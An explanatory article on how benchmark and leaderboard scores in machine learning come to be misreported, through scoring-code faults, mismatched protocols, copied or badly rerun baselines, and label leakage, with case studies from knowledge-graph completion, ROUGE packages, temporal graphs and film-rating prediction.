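# Misreported numbers in benchmark leaderboards and state-of-the-art tables

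## What are leaderboards and state-of-the-art tables, and when is a number in them misreported?

Machine learning researchers measure progress by comparing their methods on shared tests called *benchmarks*. Each benchmark is a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of methods by their score on a benchmark. The best score on record is the *state of the art*, often shortened to SOTA, whether or not anyone has checked it. Papers that introduce a new method usually include a table comparing its score with those of earlier methods. Many of these numbers come from the people who built the method, and some are wrong.

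A benchmark works only because a field agrees to use it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticism, uses a definition in which a research community typically picks the test as its shared framework. If one group reports a wrong score, the rest of the field can therefore end up comparing its own results against it.

### From photographs to a percentage

To see where a score comes from, suppose a university group photographs 10,000 leaves from 20 kinds of tree, and a botanist labels each photograph with the correct tree. The group publishes the collection as a benchmark, LeafTest, in three parts. A program learns from the 8,000 photographs in the *training set* by adjusting its internal settings until its guesses fit the botanist's labels. Developers use another 1,000, the *validation set*, to try out choices such as how long to train. They may use the last 1,000,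 the *test set*, only for the final score, because a program tuned on those photographs would do well on them without being any better at identifying leaves in general.

Leaderboards rank models by their results on a test set. "Anything goes on the training set," according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, but researchers are not supposed to tune their models on the test set. Under statistical theory, they should keep the test set locked away. In practice, they put test sets online for anyone to download, so the ban on tuning often depends on good faith.

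*Scoring code* is the program that turns a method's outputs into a score. For LeafTest, the method outputs one tree name per photograph, and the code counts how many match the botanist's and divides by 1,000. A photograph without an answer counts as wrong. An existing method, OldLeaf, gets 812 right and scores 81.2%. A year later, a second group trains NewLeaf, which gets 830 right and scores 83.0%. OldLeaf is now the *baseline*, the existing method that the second group compares its own against, and 83.0% is the state of the art on LeafTest.

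Tests of language models have more steps. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that every step, from the prompt onwards, can shift the score or introduce a bug. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) argues that the score belongs to the whole configuration of model, surrounding software, tools, prompt, stopping rule and budget. Crediting the model alone requires more experiments, such as testing several models in each of several set-ups.

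### Who computes the number, and who checks it

The NewLeaf paper prints both scores in a *comparison table*. The 83.0 is a *self-reported score* because the NewLeaf team computed it on their own machines. For the 81.2, they could either copy the score from OldLeaf's paper or run OldLeaf again. Peer reviewers read the table and may question it, but they seldom run the code.

An *aggregator* is a site that collects scores from papers or model pages and computes none itself. Papers with Code was the best known for a long time. When someone enters 81.2 and 83.0 into such a site, the numbers look more official than they did in the paper, although the evidence behind them is the same.

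On a leaderboard that takes submissions, NewLeaf's authors send in either the 1,000 answers or the program itself, and the organisers run the scoring code. The result is a *verified score*, one that someone other than the authors has computed or reproduced. If the organisers receive only the answers, they can confirm that 830 are right but have to trust that NewLeaf produced them.

Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, sorted 1,045 leaderboards for foundation models (large general-purpose models, here with at least a billion parameters) by who does which of these jobs. On 644 of them (61.63%), operators or outside contributors enter scores that somebody computed elsewhere, but 564 of those 644 were pages on Papers with Code. Of the 479 leaderboards outside that site, 428 had the operators or independent judges run the models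 on the test data. Operators who accept outside scores can still check them. For example, the operators of MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, also ask for the output files so that they can check the score themselves.

Companies are usually the first to publish scores for their newest commercial models, in technical reports, blog posts and model cards (the documentation that accompanies a model). Independent verification follows weeks to months after release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026).

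### Five ways to get a wrong number

A *misreported number* is a published score that differs from the score the stated method gets under the stated evaluation rules. The definition covers both accidental errors, such as typos, and fraud.

The crudest cause of a misreported number is fabrication. NewLeaf reports 88.0% for a test run that never took place. The figure looks like any measured one, so readers can expose it only by rerunning the test or requesting the 1,000 answers.

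Errors in scoring code are harder to notice, even for the people who wrote it. Say NewLeaf crashes on 50 dark photographs and returns nothing. The rules count those as wrong, but a faulty script drops them and divides the 830 correct answers by 950 instead of 1,000, which gives 87.4% instead of 83.0%. The script finishes normally and the number is plausible. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) documents similar errors in benchmarks for root-cause analysis, the search for the component that made a large software system fail. In released evaluation code, the choice of input table, the handling of failed outputs and the denominator changed the conclusions without producing an error message.

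A number is also misreported when it comes from a different evaluation protocol but keeps the same name. LeafTest allows one guess per photograph. If the NewLeaf paper allows five guesses and counts a success if the right tree is among them, it might report 96%, still labeled "accuracy on LeafTest". Zhao and colleagues give a real case from a site called LLM-Leaderboard. Its scores came from ten-shot runs, in which the model sees ten worked examples before each question, not zero-shot runs, in which it sees none.

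A number can be misreported without anyone running an experiment, when somebody copies it wrongly, typing 82.1 for 81.2 or taking the figure from the validation column. Some bad entries are obvious, such as the hundreds of impossible −1 scores that the same researchers found on the SeaEval leaderboard, but the 82.1 can only be spotted by checking OldLeaf's paper.

Finally, researchers may run a baseline badly. NewLeaf retests OldLeaf on photographs shrunk to the size that suits NewLeaf's own program, and reports 76.4% for a method that scores 81.2%.

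This definition can be applied only when the rules behind a number are stated. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings, but said outsiders cannot trace the exact source because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words). According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI later compared four popular software libraries for running these tests and found that they used different prompts and temperatures; one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Both Claude scores may be exactly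 right for the settings behind them, so without knowing those settings, we cannot conclude that either was misreported.

### Too high and too low

People tend to picture a misreported number as an inflated one. In a comparison table the damage can come from either row.

| LeafTest scores as printed | OldLeaf (baseline) | NewLeaf | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 81.2 | 83.0 | 1.8 points |
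| NewLeaf too high (50 failures dropped) | 81.2 | 87.4 | 6.2 points |
| OldLeaf too low (shrunken photographs) | 76.4 | 83.0 | 6.6 points |

When the new method's score is reported too high, the next group has to beat 87.4%, which no method has reached, and a sound method that scores 85% looks like a failure. When the baseline's score is reported too low, most of the improvement is not real, even though NewLeaf's 83.0% is correct. If NewLeaf had scored 80%, the table would show a gain of 3.6 points for a method that is worse than the old one.

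In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs. The papers reported better reasoning, in some cases even when the rewards were random. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, their analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that most of the seven gave the model a score before training that was far below the official figure from the developers of Qwen, the model family used, or below the results of standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one does when properly tested. The analysis lists remedies that don't change the model: the correct answer format, better extraction of the answer from the model's text, the recommended temperature, and a few worked examples in the prompt. Scores from different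 evaluators are never strictly comparable, but that is a weak defence of a claimed gain that better settings alone could produce.

A baseline score that is reported too low probably goes uncorrected for longer than a record that is reported too high. Rivals who can't beat a record have a reason to check it, whereas a low baseline makes the paper that reports it look better, and the people most likely to object are those who developed the older method.

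Either error does the most harm when it changes the ranking of the methods. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when image classification led the field, model rankings carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures did not. If a benchmark is useful mainly for its ranking, a half-point error between two close rivals can do more harm than a five-point error at the bottom of the table.

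### Accurate numbers that mislead

A score can mislead readers without being misreported, for example when it is an accurate score on a flawed test. If the botanist mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 test photographs, a method that names those trees correctly loses 3 points. NewLeaf's 83.0% is still its correct score under LeafTest's rules. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took five benchmarks with public results for each task, removed the tasks that an automated audit had flagged as defective, and recomputed the pass rates. Even when it removed only the tasks with major defects, the scores changed enough to affect decisions about rank.

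The other sort is an accurate score chosen from many. Suppose 20 groups enter methods that would each identify 83% of leaves correctly in the long run. On 1,000 photographs, luck moves a score by about 1.2 points either way (one standard error), and the best of 20 independent scores would on average be a little over 2 points too high, at about 85%. Methods tested on the same photographs share some of their luck, so the real excess would be smaller. All 20 scores are correct, but the highest tends to overstate how well its method will do on new leaves.

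*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. ("Verified" means that people screened the tasks, not that anyone checked the scores.) Two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%. Corrected for the luck of the winner, their score falls slightly, to 78.3%. The effect on the ranking is larger, since 13 models end up in a top tier whose order can't be determined from the 500 tasks.

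Selecting which result to report becomes misreporting when the result is described falsely. For example, if a group trains NewLeaf 20 times and reports the best run, labeling it "our best of 20" is accurate, but labeling it the average is misreporting.

A correct lead can also mean less than readers suppose. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards that average over several tasks or datasets. A lead counted as fragile if the winner beat its rival on no more than 60% of the tasks, if the average gap was small relative to its variation across tasks, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer would reverse the order. The averages were not in dispute, but more than half of the comparisons were fragile by at least one of these criteria.

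### Why the numbers matter

The standard historical study is *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, by Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021). They took around 2,000 results for 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code and linked them to the papers and institutions behind them. Communities that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark over time were more likely to improve the state of the art, and a new record was a turning point for many others working on the same problem. They warn against extending these findings beyond the benchmarks they selected. Their data also came from an aggregator, so the analysis treated any misreported records in it as real.

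The European Commission's summary, AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), says benchmarks have become one of the major indicators of a new paper's quality since about 2016. It adds that careers and project funding may come to depend on good scores as a benchmark gains influence, though the study offers this more as an observation than a measurement.

The phrase "state of the art" is still common in paper abstracts. Oh searched for it and its variants in the abstracts of accepted papers at six large conferences. In 2025, the share of abstracts containing them ranged from about 20% at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, to 41% at CVPR, its counterpart in computer vision, where it had been 53% in 2021. These figures are rough because the search misses claims worded differently and includes abstracts that only mention someone else's state-of-the-art method.

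Rankings seem to have less influence on which model a researcher uses. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts. Seven said they chose a language model mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Researchers in natural language processing mentioned pressure to show a comparison with the state of the art, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none.

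## How can scoring code produce a wrong number that looks right?

The faulty script in the LeafTest example divided by 950 instead of 1,000, and anyone who counted the test photographs would find the mistake. Faults in real scoring code are often harder to see because each line can look reasonable.

### Ties that went to the right answer

A *knowledge graph* is a database of three-part facts such as (Lisbon, capital of, Portugal). Every such database has gaps, and *knowledge graph completion* is the task of filling them. To test a method, researchers hide the last part of a known fact and have the method score every entity in the database as a possible answer. They then sort the entities by score and record the rank of the hidden one. They usually remove other true answers first, so that the method isn't penalized for ranking them highly.

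The headline figure is the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). If the right answers to N test questions come out at ranks r₁ to r_N, then

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53, and a perfect method scores 1. Nearly all the credit comes from the top few places. Moving up from second to first adds 0.5 to that question's score, while moving from 100th to 50th adds 0.01.

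The formula doesn't specify how to rank the right answer when a wrong one has exactly the same score. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) lists five policies. The right answer can take the best rank in the tied group, the worst, the average or a random one, or the program can rank the tied entities in the order it received them. For most methods the choice hardly matters, because exact ties are rare.

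In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that ties between right and wrong answers were common for some newer neural networks on FB15k-237, a standard benchmark. In one example, a network named ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers exactly the same score as the right one. ConvKB's scoring code put the right answer first in the list before sorting. Many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order, so the right answer stayed ahead of everything it tied with. If no wrong answer scored higher, it ranked first and earned the full credit of 1. With random tie-breaking, its expected rank would be about 4,261, the middle of the 8,521 tied entries, and its expected credit would be about 0.001.

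Under the favourable rule, a program that gave every entity the same score, whatever the question, would get a perfect MRR.

The ties came from ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative values with zero. For the correct facts in FB15k-237, it zeroed 87% of the values in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, a related network, against 41% in ConvE, an earlier one. This left so little to distinguish the facts that many got identical scores. On average, 125 wrong answers tied with the right one for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE. That is only around 1% of the entities, but MRR gives so much weight to the top ranks that these ties can change it substantially. A right answer that shares first place with 197 others gets a credit of 1 under the favourable rule and about 0.03 on average under a random one.

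Sun and colleagues reran the methods with the developers' code and settings, except that they changed how ties were broken and fixed a separate bug in the code for a network called KBAT.

| MRR on FB15k-237 | Published | Ties favour the right answer | Random ties | Ties go against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
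| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

With random tie-breaking, ConvE's score barely changes, while CapsE's drops from 61% higher than ConvE's to less than half of it. ConvE's developers had already used something close to random tie-breaking, so the published comparisons presented scores computed under two different rules as the same metric.

KBAT fell just as far, from 0.518 to 0.157, because of a bug that leaked test facts into *negative sampling*. This step makes false facts for the network to learn from, usually by swapping one part of a true fact. If the program checks the test set to avoid producing a "false" fact that is actually true, test facts never appear among the false examples, and the network can learn from their absence. KBAT has ConvKB as its last layer and its developers used the same favourable rule for ties, but once the bug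 is fixed, its score is the same however ties are broken.

Sun and colleagues first became suspicious because some methods' published gains differed sharply between benchmarks. CapsE's MRR was 61% above ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 3% below it on WN18RR, a benchmark of relations between words. ConvKB's was 22% above ConvE's on FB15k-237 and 42% below it on WN18RR. KBAT gained 59% on FB15k-237 and 2% on WN18RR. RotatE and TuckER, whose developers had not favoured the right answer in ties, gained between 4% and 11% on both. Uneven gains aren't proof of a fault, since a method can suit one kind of data better than another. Here they did point to the fault, because random tie-breaking barely changed the scores of CapsE and ConvKB on WN18RR, where neither had outperformed ConvE.

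Sun and colleagues recommend removing the advantage by placing the right answer at random among the candidates. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) instead recommends a rank midway between the best and the worst possible. This also removes the advantage but needs no random draw, and if a program scores every candidate equally, the right answer lands in the middle of the list.

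### Many programs for one score

Knowledge graph researchers had no agreed rule for ties. Many text summarisation researchers got wrong numbers even though they had a scoring rule and a reference program.

ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is a family of scores that compare a machine-written summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Each version has a *precision* (how much of the machine's summary matches the person's) and a *recall* (how much of the person's summary matches the machine's). Papers usually report F1, which balances the two.

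The original program is called ROUGE-1.5.5. Programmers later wrote more convenient packages, some of which run the original while others compute the score with their own code. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, was the first to validate these packages against the original. Grusky searched 100,582 papers from major machine learning and language venues, found 2,834 that computed ROUGE, and reviewed 831 associated code releases. Grusky then tested 17 packages on summaries of about 13,000 news articles. The summaries came from Lead-3, a rule that copies an article's first three sentences, and a package passed only if its scores matched the original's.

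Of 2,834 papers, only 999 (35%) named their ROUGE software, and 755 of those (76%) cited a package with scoring errors. If the other 1,835 chose their software in the same way, more than 2,000 papers in total used a faulty package. The one correct package came bundled with a faulty one of the same name.

A paper can cite a faulty package and still print a correct number, so the 76% is not the share of wrong scores. For example, 125 papers cite BZ/pyrouge, which always applies *stemming* (cutting words down to their stems, so that "runs" matches "running"). Its scores are wrong for anyone who wanted no stemming, but with stemming they agreed with the original on every test article. Only 5% of papers list their settings, so for most papers readers can't tell whether the scores are correct.

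One defect shows how reasonable an error can look. MS/rouge, a package from Microsoft, is the most popular one for scoring image captions. It computes ROUGE-L with the general formula for combining precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, the F-score is the usual F1. MS/rouge sets β to 1.2, which gives recall more weight. For a text with a precision of 30% and a recall of 50%, F1 is 37.5, but MS/rouge reports 39.3. The package's version history suggests that a programmer confused two settings of the original program and used 1.2, which belongs to a different score called ROUGE-W. According to a comment in the code, the value was updated "based on discussion with Hovey", and the same file credits Hovey as one of the two people who described ROUGE-L. Anyone who read that comment would probably have thought 1.2 was a deliberate choice.

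For Lead-3, switching from F1 to this formula adds 1.2 points to ROUGE-L. The average difference between the five best models on the same summarisation benchmark was about 0.5 points. If every method in a table were scored with MS/rouge, some but not all of the error would cancel out, because the formula raises scores only where recall exceeds precision, which favours methods that write longer summaries.

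AJ/pyrouge makes a cruder error by treating every letter as a word. This inflates scores because different words can share letters, as "cat" and "act" share all three. Grusky ran Lead-3 through this package and got a ROUGE-1 of 73.89 instead of 40.34, far above the best published model's 47.78. AJ/pyrouge runs the original program internally, so a researcher could truthfully write that the score came from the official ROUGE-1.5.5.

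Even the same package can give different scores from one version to the next. PT/files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, offered it as an option until July 2020, and has since applied it by default. On Lead-3, stemming alone adds 1.7 points to ROUGE-1. The reported scores for the language model BART appear to predate the change in default, so anyone who installs the package today and follows the same steps will get different numbers.

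### Labels that arrived early

The errors in ROUGE packages were counting errors. Another fault, which became known in November 2026, was in the order in which a program supplied data.

The Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) is a collection of records of who interacted with whom, and when. In its *node affinity* task, a method predicts how someone's future interactions will be divided, such as a listener's time among music genres. Besides the music dataset, the task has three others, which cover posts to Reddit communities, transactions in cryptocurrency tokens, and farm trade between countries. The trade data is yearly and the rest is daily. The score, NDCG@10, has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the method's top ten includes the largest true shares.

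*Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2023), which introduced the task, reported that very simple methods competed with neural networks or beat them. One method predicts that the next label (the true division of interactions) will equal the last one, and another predicts a moving average of past labels. TGB's *Rules for Leaderboard Submissions* allow both, because a method may update its memory with test data during the test. This is fair as long as the labels describe the past, just as a weather forecaster can use yesterday's weather to predict tomorrow's.

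*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that TGB's evaluation program gives models labels that contain information from the future. According to TGB's documentation, each label in the daily datasets describes the week after its date. The program releases the label as soon as it has scored the prediction, so models can use it for the next day's prediction, when most of that week is still to come. Wang and colleagues matched the labels against the raw interactions and found that the documentation was also wrong. Each label describes a single day, about five days after its date.

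Suppose that on 10 March a method has to predict a Reddit user's posts on 15 March. It has already received the labels dated 5 to 9 March, which contain the user's true activity for 10 to 14 March, so it is forecasting only one day ahead instead of five.

Wang and colleagues wrote a corrected version of the program that withholds each label until the day the label describes is over, but keeps the same data, questions and scoring rule. They then retrained and retested NAVIS, the leading neural method, which has one version that uses past labels and another that uses only the interactions. The table gives their scores before and after the correction. Some of the "before" figures for NAVIS come from its developers' paper.

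| NDCG@10, original → corrected | Music genres | Reddit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| Moving average of labels | 0.509 → 0.476 | 0.559 → 0.531 | 0.508 → 0.451 |
| NAVIS, reading labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS, reading interactions | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |

Scores fall for every method that reads labels and stay the same for the version of NAVIS that doesn't. This changes which of these four methods ranks first on all three datasets. On genres and Reddit, the label-reading version of NAVIS loses first place to the other version, and on tokens the moving average takes first. In the audit's full ranking of eight methods, the label-reading NAVIS drops from joint first to seventh on tokens. Some of the new gaps are tiny (0.003 between the two versions on Reddit),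 though the order there was the same in all three training runs.

The yearly trade data has a different leak. Each year's trades carry the same date as the question about that year, and TGB's program feeds them to the model before the question. A counter that adds up those trades scores a perfect 1.000 without learning anything, but 0.855 when the trades are withheld. Withholding them also lowers the score of the interaction-reading version of NAVIS from 0.998 to 0.863. Its developers also published 0.863, but Wang and colleagues could not work out which set-up had produced that figure. The published number may well be right, even though the released code gives a different one when run unmodified.

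The leak also affected how researchers explained the results. *Revisting Node Affinity Prediction In Temporal Graphs* (Feldman, Mantri and colleagues, 2026), which introduced NAVIS, attributed the success of the simple rules to the way neural networks were trained for the task. The early labels account for part of that success, but probably not all of it. The corrected moving average still scores above the published results of TGNv2, an earlier neural network that takes only interactions as input, on all three daily datasets. NAVIS is the only neural method that Wang and colleagues retested, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

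People outside the benchmark's own field have also relied on the ranking. *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs* (2026), a study predicting which shares institutional investors will hold, took most of its candidate models from the TGB leaderboard.

### Why the usual checks miss these faults

Peer reviewers judge the paper, and most of these faults were outside it. CapsE, ConvKB and KBAT all appeared at leading language conferences, and NAVIS appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A reviewer of the NAVIS paper could have checked every equation without finding the early labels, because they came from the benchmark's program, not the model. Wang and colleagues call such violations "invisible at the model level". The knowledge graph papers are a partial exception, because reviewers could have questioned the lopsided results reported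 on FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

Method developers can take precautions against leakage and still miss the problem. In *DyNA-Mixer*, Zheng, Wang and Lin (2026) describe a new method for the TGB task that reads past labels. They add each label to the method's history only after it has made its prediction, and write that this "prevents leakage". This keeps the method from seeing the answer to the current question, but not from seeing earlier labels that describe days still to come. They report a score of 0.523 on the token data, which is 17.8% above the 0.444 of the version of NAVIS that reads interactions and about 2% above the 0.513 of the version that reads labels, which had the same early information. Nobody has yet published a score for DyNA-Mixer under the corrected program.

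Releasing code lets other people find a fault, but someone still has to look. TGB's label script and data files had been public and unchanged since 2023, and the line with the 1.2 was in a package that hundreds of papers used. Similar faults went unnoticed in forecasting code that discarded part of the test data, and in the graders of some agent leaderboards. Faults are harder to find when the code isn't public. TransGate, another knowledge graph method with a large gain on FB15k-237 and none on WN18RR, had no public implementation, so Sun and colleagues couldn't retest it.

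Public code can also do something that the accompanying paper doesn't mention. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined UB-GOLD, a benchmark for spotting unusual graphs such as toxic molecules. Training programs save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as it trains, and UB-GOLD's code keeps whichever checkpoint does best on the test set. The benchmark's paper discloses that its developers tuned other settings on test scores and that the results are upper bounds, but it doesn't mention the checkpoint rule. Compared with using the last checkpoint, the rule raised the average score of 12 methods by 5.1 points, on a scale where random guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. The top two methods stayed on top either way, but the order below them depended partly on the rule. Lu and Yan also found that eight of 14 other codebases used test labels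 to choose checkpoints or settings.

Small error bars don't rule out a fault in the scoring code. Researchers usually calculate them by training a method several times from different random starting points and measuring how much the score varies. A scoring fault shifts every run in the same direction, so the scores are close together but all wrong. For NAVIS, the standard deviation across three runs was at most 0.0004, while removing the early labels lowered the score of its label-reading version by 0.020 to 0.074, so the error was at least about 50 times the standard deviation.

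A more useful check is to score something whose correct result is known in advance. A program that gives every answer the same score should do no better than chance, so an MRR of 1 would have exposed the tie-breaking rule in minutes. It is just as suspicious when a counter gets a perfect score for forecasting next year's trade, or when a rule that copies three sentences beats every published summarisation model. But this check catches only large errors. The extra 1.2 points from the MS/rouge formula would look like an ordinary result for Lead-3, and Grusky could identify errors of that size only by comparing the packages with the original program, one summary at a time.

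## How does a number pass from one paper's table to the next?

Once a score is published, researchers can copy it into the comparison tables of later papers. They don't need the code behind the score to do this, so they have no chance to find a fault in that code. They can instead rerun the old method, as the NewLeaf group could do with OldLeaf.

### Copy or rerun?

Copying published numbers saves time, which matters when a table lists a dozen baselines and each takes days to train. It also preserves the tuning of the original developers, who know the method best and wanted it to do well. And it stops researchers who propose a new method from weakening a rival, on purpose or not, because they have to beat a number that somebody else produced.

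Copying a score into a new table leaves out the conditions under which it was measured. Any error in the original score is copied too. If the score is correct but comes from a different data split, prompt or tie-breaking rule, the new table puts it in the same column as scores it can't be compared with.

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020. Recent papers tended to copy scores from earlier work and claim an improvement over them, without confirming that the data were the same or that the scores were comparable. The usual metric in machine translation, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a machine's translation shares with a human one, and its value depends on details such as how the software splits text into words.

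Rerunning the baselines avoids this, since every method gets the same data and scoring code. It can also expose old errors, as it did for the knowledge graph methods whose scores collapsed when ties were broken at random. But the person rerunning a baseline is usually someone proposing a competing method, who has spent months on that method and perhaps an afternoon on the baseline. They look for a bug when their own method scores badly, but have little reason to look for one when the baseline does, because that is the result they hoped for. The baseline's score can therefore come out too low without any dishonesty.

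For a decade, research on search engines often compared new methods with weak baselines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) compared results published since 1998 with those from TREC, a series of evaluations in which organisers scored many groups' systems on shared document collections. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but their baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic system. Copying published TREC scores would have given these researchers much stronger baselines, and those scores had been public for years.

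The two practices can combine when one group reruns a baseline badly and later groups copy its published score. The score then looks like an established result for the method, although the method's inventors never produced it.

### The film-rating score that was wrong for years

MovieLens 10M is a collection of about ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random tenth of them and have a method predict the hidden ratings from the rest. The score is the *root mean square error* (RMSE). If the method predicts p₁ to p_N and the real ratings are r₁ to r_N, then

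RMSE = √(((p₁ − r₁)² + (p₂ − r₂)² + … + (p_N − r_N)²) / N)

Lower is better, and a perfect method scores 0. Errors of 0, 0.5 and 1 star give √(1.25 / 3), or about 0.65. Because of the squaring, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star.

A standard method for this task is *matrix factorization*. It gives every user and every film a list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the known ratings. A Bayesian version from 2008, called BPMF, draws many plausible sets of these numbers and averages their predictions.

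In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) traced the published scores on this benchmark to their sources. BPMF's RMSE of 0.8197, among the worst in the table, came from a 2016 paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, which introduced a competing method with a score of 0.7682. A second 2016 paper, which introduced another competitor, gives the same RMSE for BPMF. Readers of these papers would have concluded that BPMF was obsolete.

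Rendle and his co-authors then ran the old methods again.

| RMSE on MovieLens 10M (lower is better) | Published | Careful rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, under the name RSVD | 0.8256 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, under the name Biased MF | 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization (BPMF) | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| LLORMA, a new method in 2013 | 0.7815 | not rerun |
| MRMA, the best new method on record (2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |

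When set up properly, BPMF matched the best published method. Ordinary matrix factorization did better than several newer methods, including LLORMA.

The rerun used a standard setup with libFM, a public library. For the Bayesian version, the main decisions were how long to make the lists and how many sets of numbers to draw, and increasing either improved the results (the 0.7633 comes from lists of 512 numbers). For the ordinary version, the rerun covered only eight combinations of two settings, with values close to ones that had worked before on similar data.

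Rendle wrote libFM, and Koren was on the team that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, so they knew which methods to try but were not neutral. They then tested SVD++ and timeSVD++, two extensions of matrix factorization that Koren had introduced about a decade earlier, and got 0.7563 and 0.7523. A further variant reached 0.7485, which beats MRMA by about 0.015, nearly as much as the improvement of about 0.018 from LLORMA to MRMA over four years.

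Two things weaken that second comparison. The extended models also received a list of the films each user had rated, including films in the test set (though not the ratings themselves). Rendle and colleagues followed the convention of the Netflix Prize in doing this, and found that a stricter version was only slightly worse. They also didn't retune the newer methods, and they accept that more careful tuning might improve them. The experiment therefore establishes that the published baselines were far too weak to support the claims of progress, but not that the old methods are better. The plain model's 0.7633 is enough to establish this, since that model needed no extra information.

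### Why the good practices didn't help

The MovieLens papers met the usual standards of care. Many reported standard deviations, and the differences between methods were statistically significant. The 2017 paper on MRMA gives a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its BPMF result, and the gap between 0.8197 and 0.7633 is about 140 times that. As with faults in scoring code, repeated runs don't reveal the error, because a badly configured baseline can give consistently bad results.

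Reproducibility didn't help either. The data were public, the protocol was simple, and matrix factorization had plenty of implementations, so anyone could have rerun a badly configured baseline and got the same bad score. That would have confirmed the number, but a reader might easily have taken it as confirmation that the method was weak.

The third safeguard is a search over settings, in which authors try many values and report the best. The search can stop short of the good values, and people who don't know a method have trouble telling when to extend it. The search also leaves out some choices, such as whether to shuffle the training data, centre the ratings around zero, or stop training early. Someone with experience of the method makes these choices without thinking and may not write them down, so other people don't know about them.

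One clue was that RSVD and Biased MF, which are essentially the same method, had published scores of 0.8256 and 0.803. ALS-WR, which fits the same model by a different procedure, had 0.7830. The spread among these three scores is more than twice the improvement from LLORMA to MRMA. But the methods had different names and came from different papers, so a reader had to know them well to see that their scores should agree.

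Contrary to the usual advice, Rendle and colleagues would discourage researchers from running as many baselines as possible for each paper, because the results are unreliable. They recommend taking baseline scores from standard benchmarks that a whole community has worked on. Their argument supports copying scores, but only where somebody had a reason to make the copied score good. In the Netflix Prize, a better score counted no matter how old the method was. On MovieLens 10M, a researcher who tuned a 2008 method would have struggled to publish the result, so the weak scores stood for about five years.

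In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network recommendation methods from leading conferences and managed only seven with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. They also describe how a neural method that beat poorly tuned competitors becomes the standard baseline for the next neural method, until after a few rounds nobody includes the simple methods any more. The claimed progress can then be an illusion even if every score in the newest table is correct.

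### When the baseline is the same model before training

In recent research on language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises. The baseline is the model before that training, and its score ought to be easy to get right. Researchers already have the model, so they don't need to copy a score from another paper or learn a rival's method.

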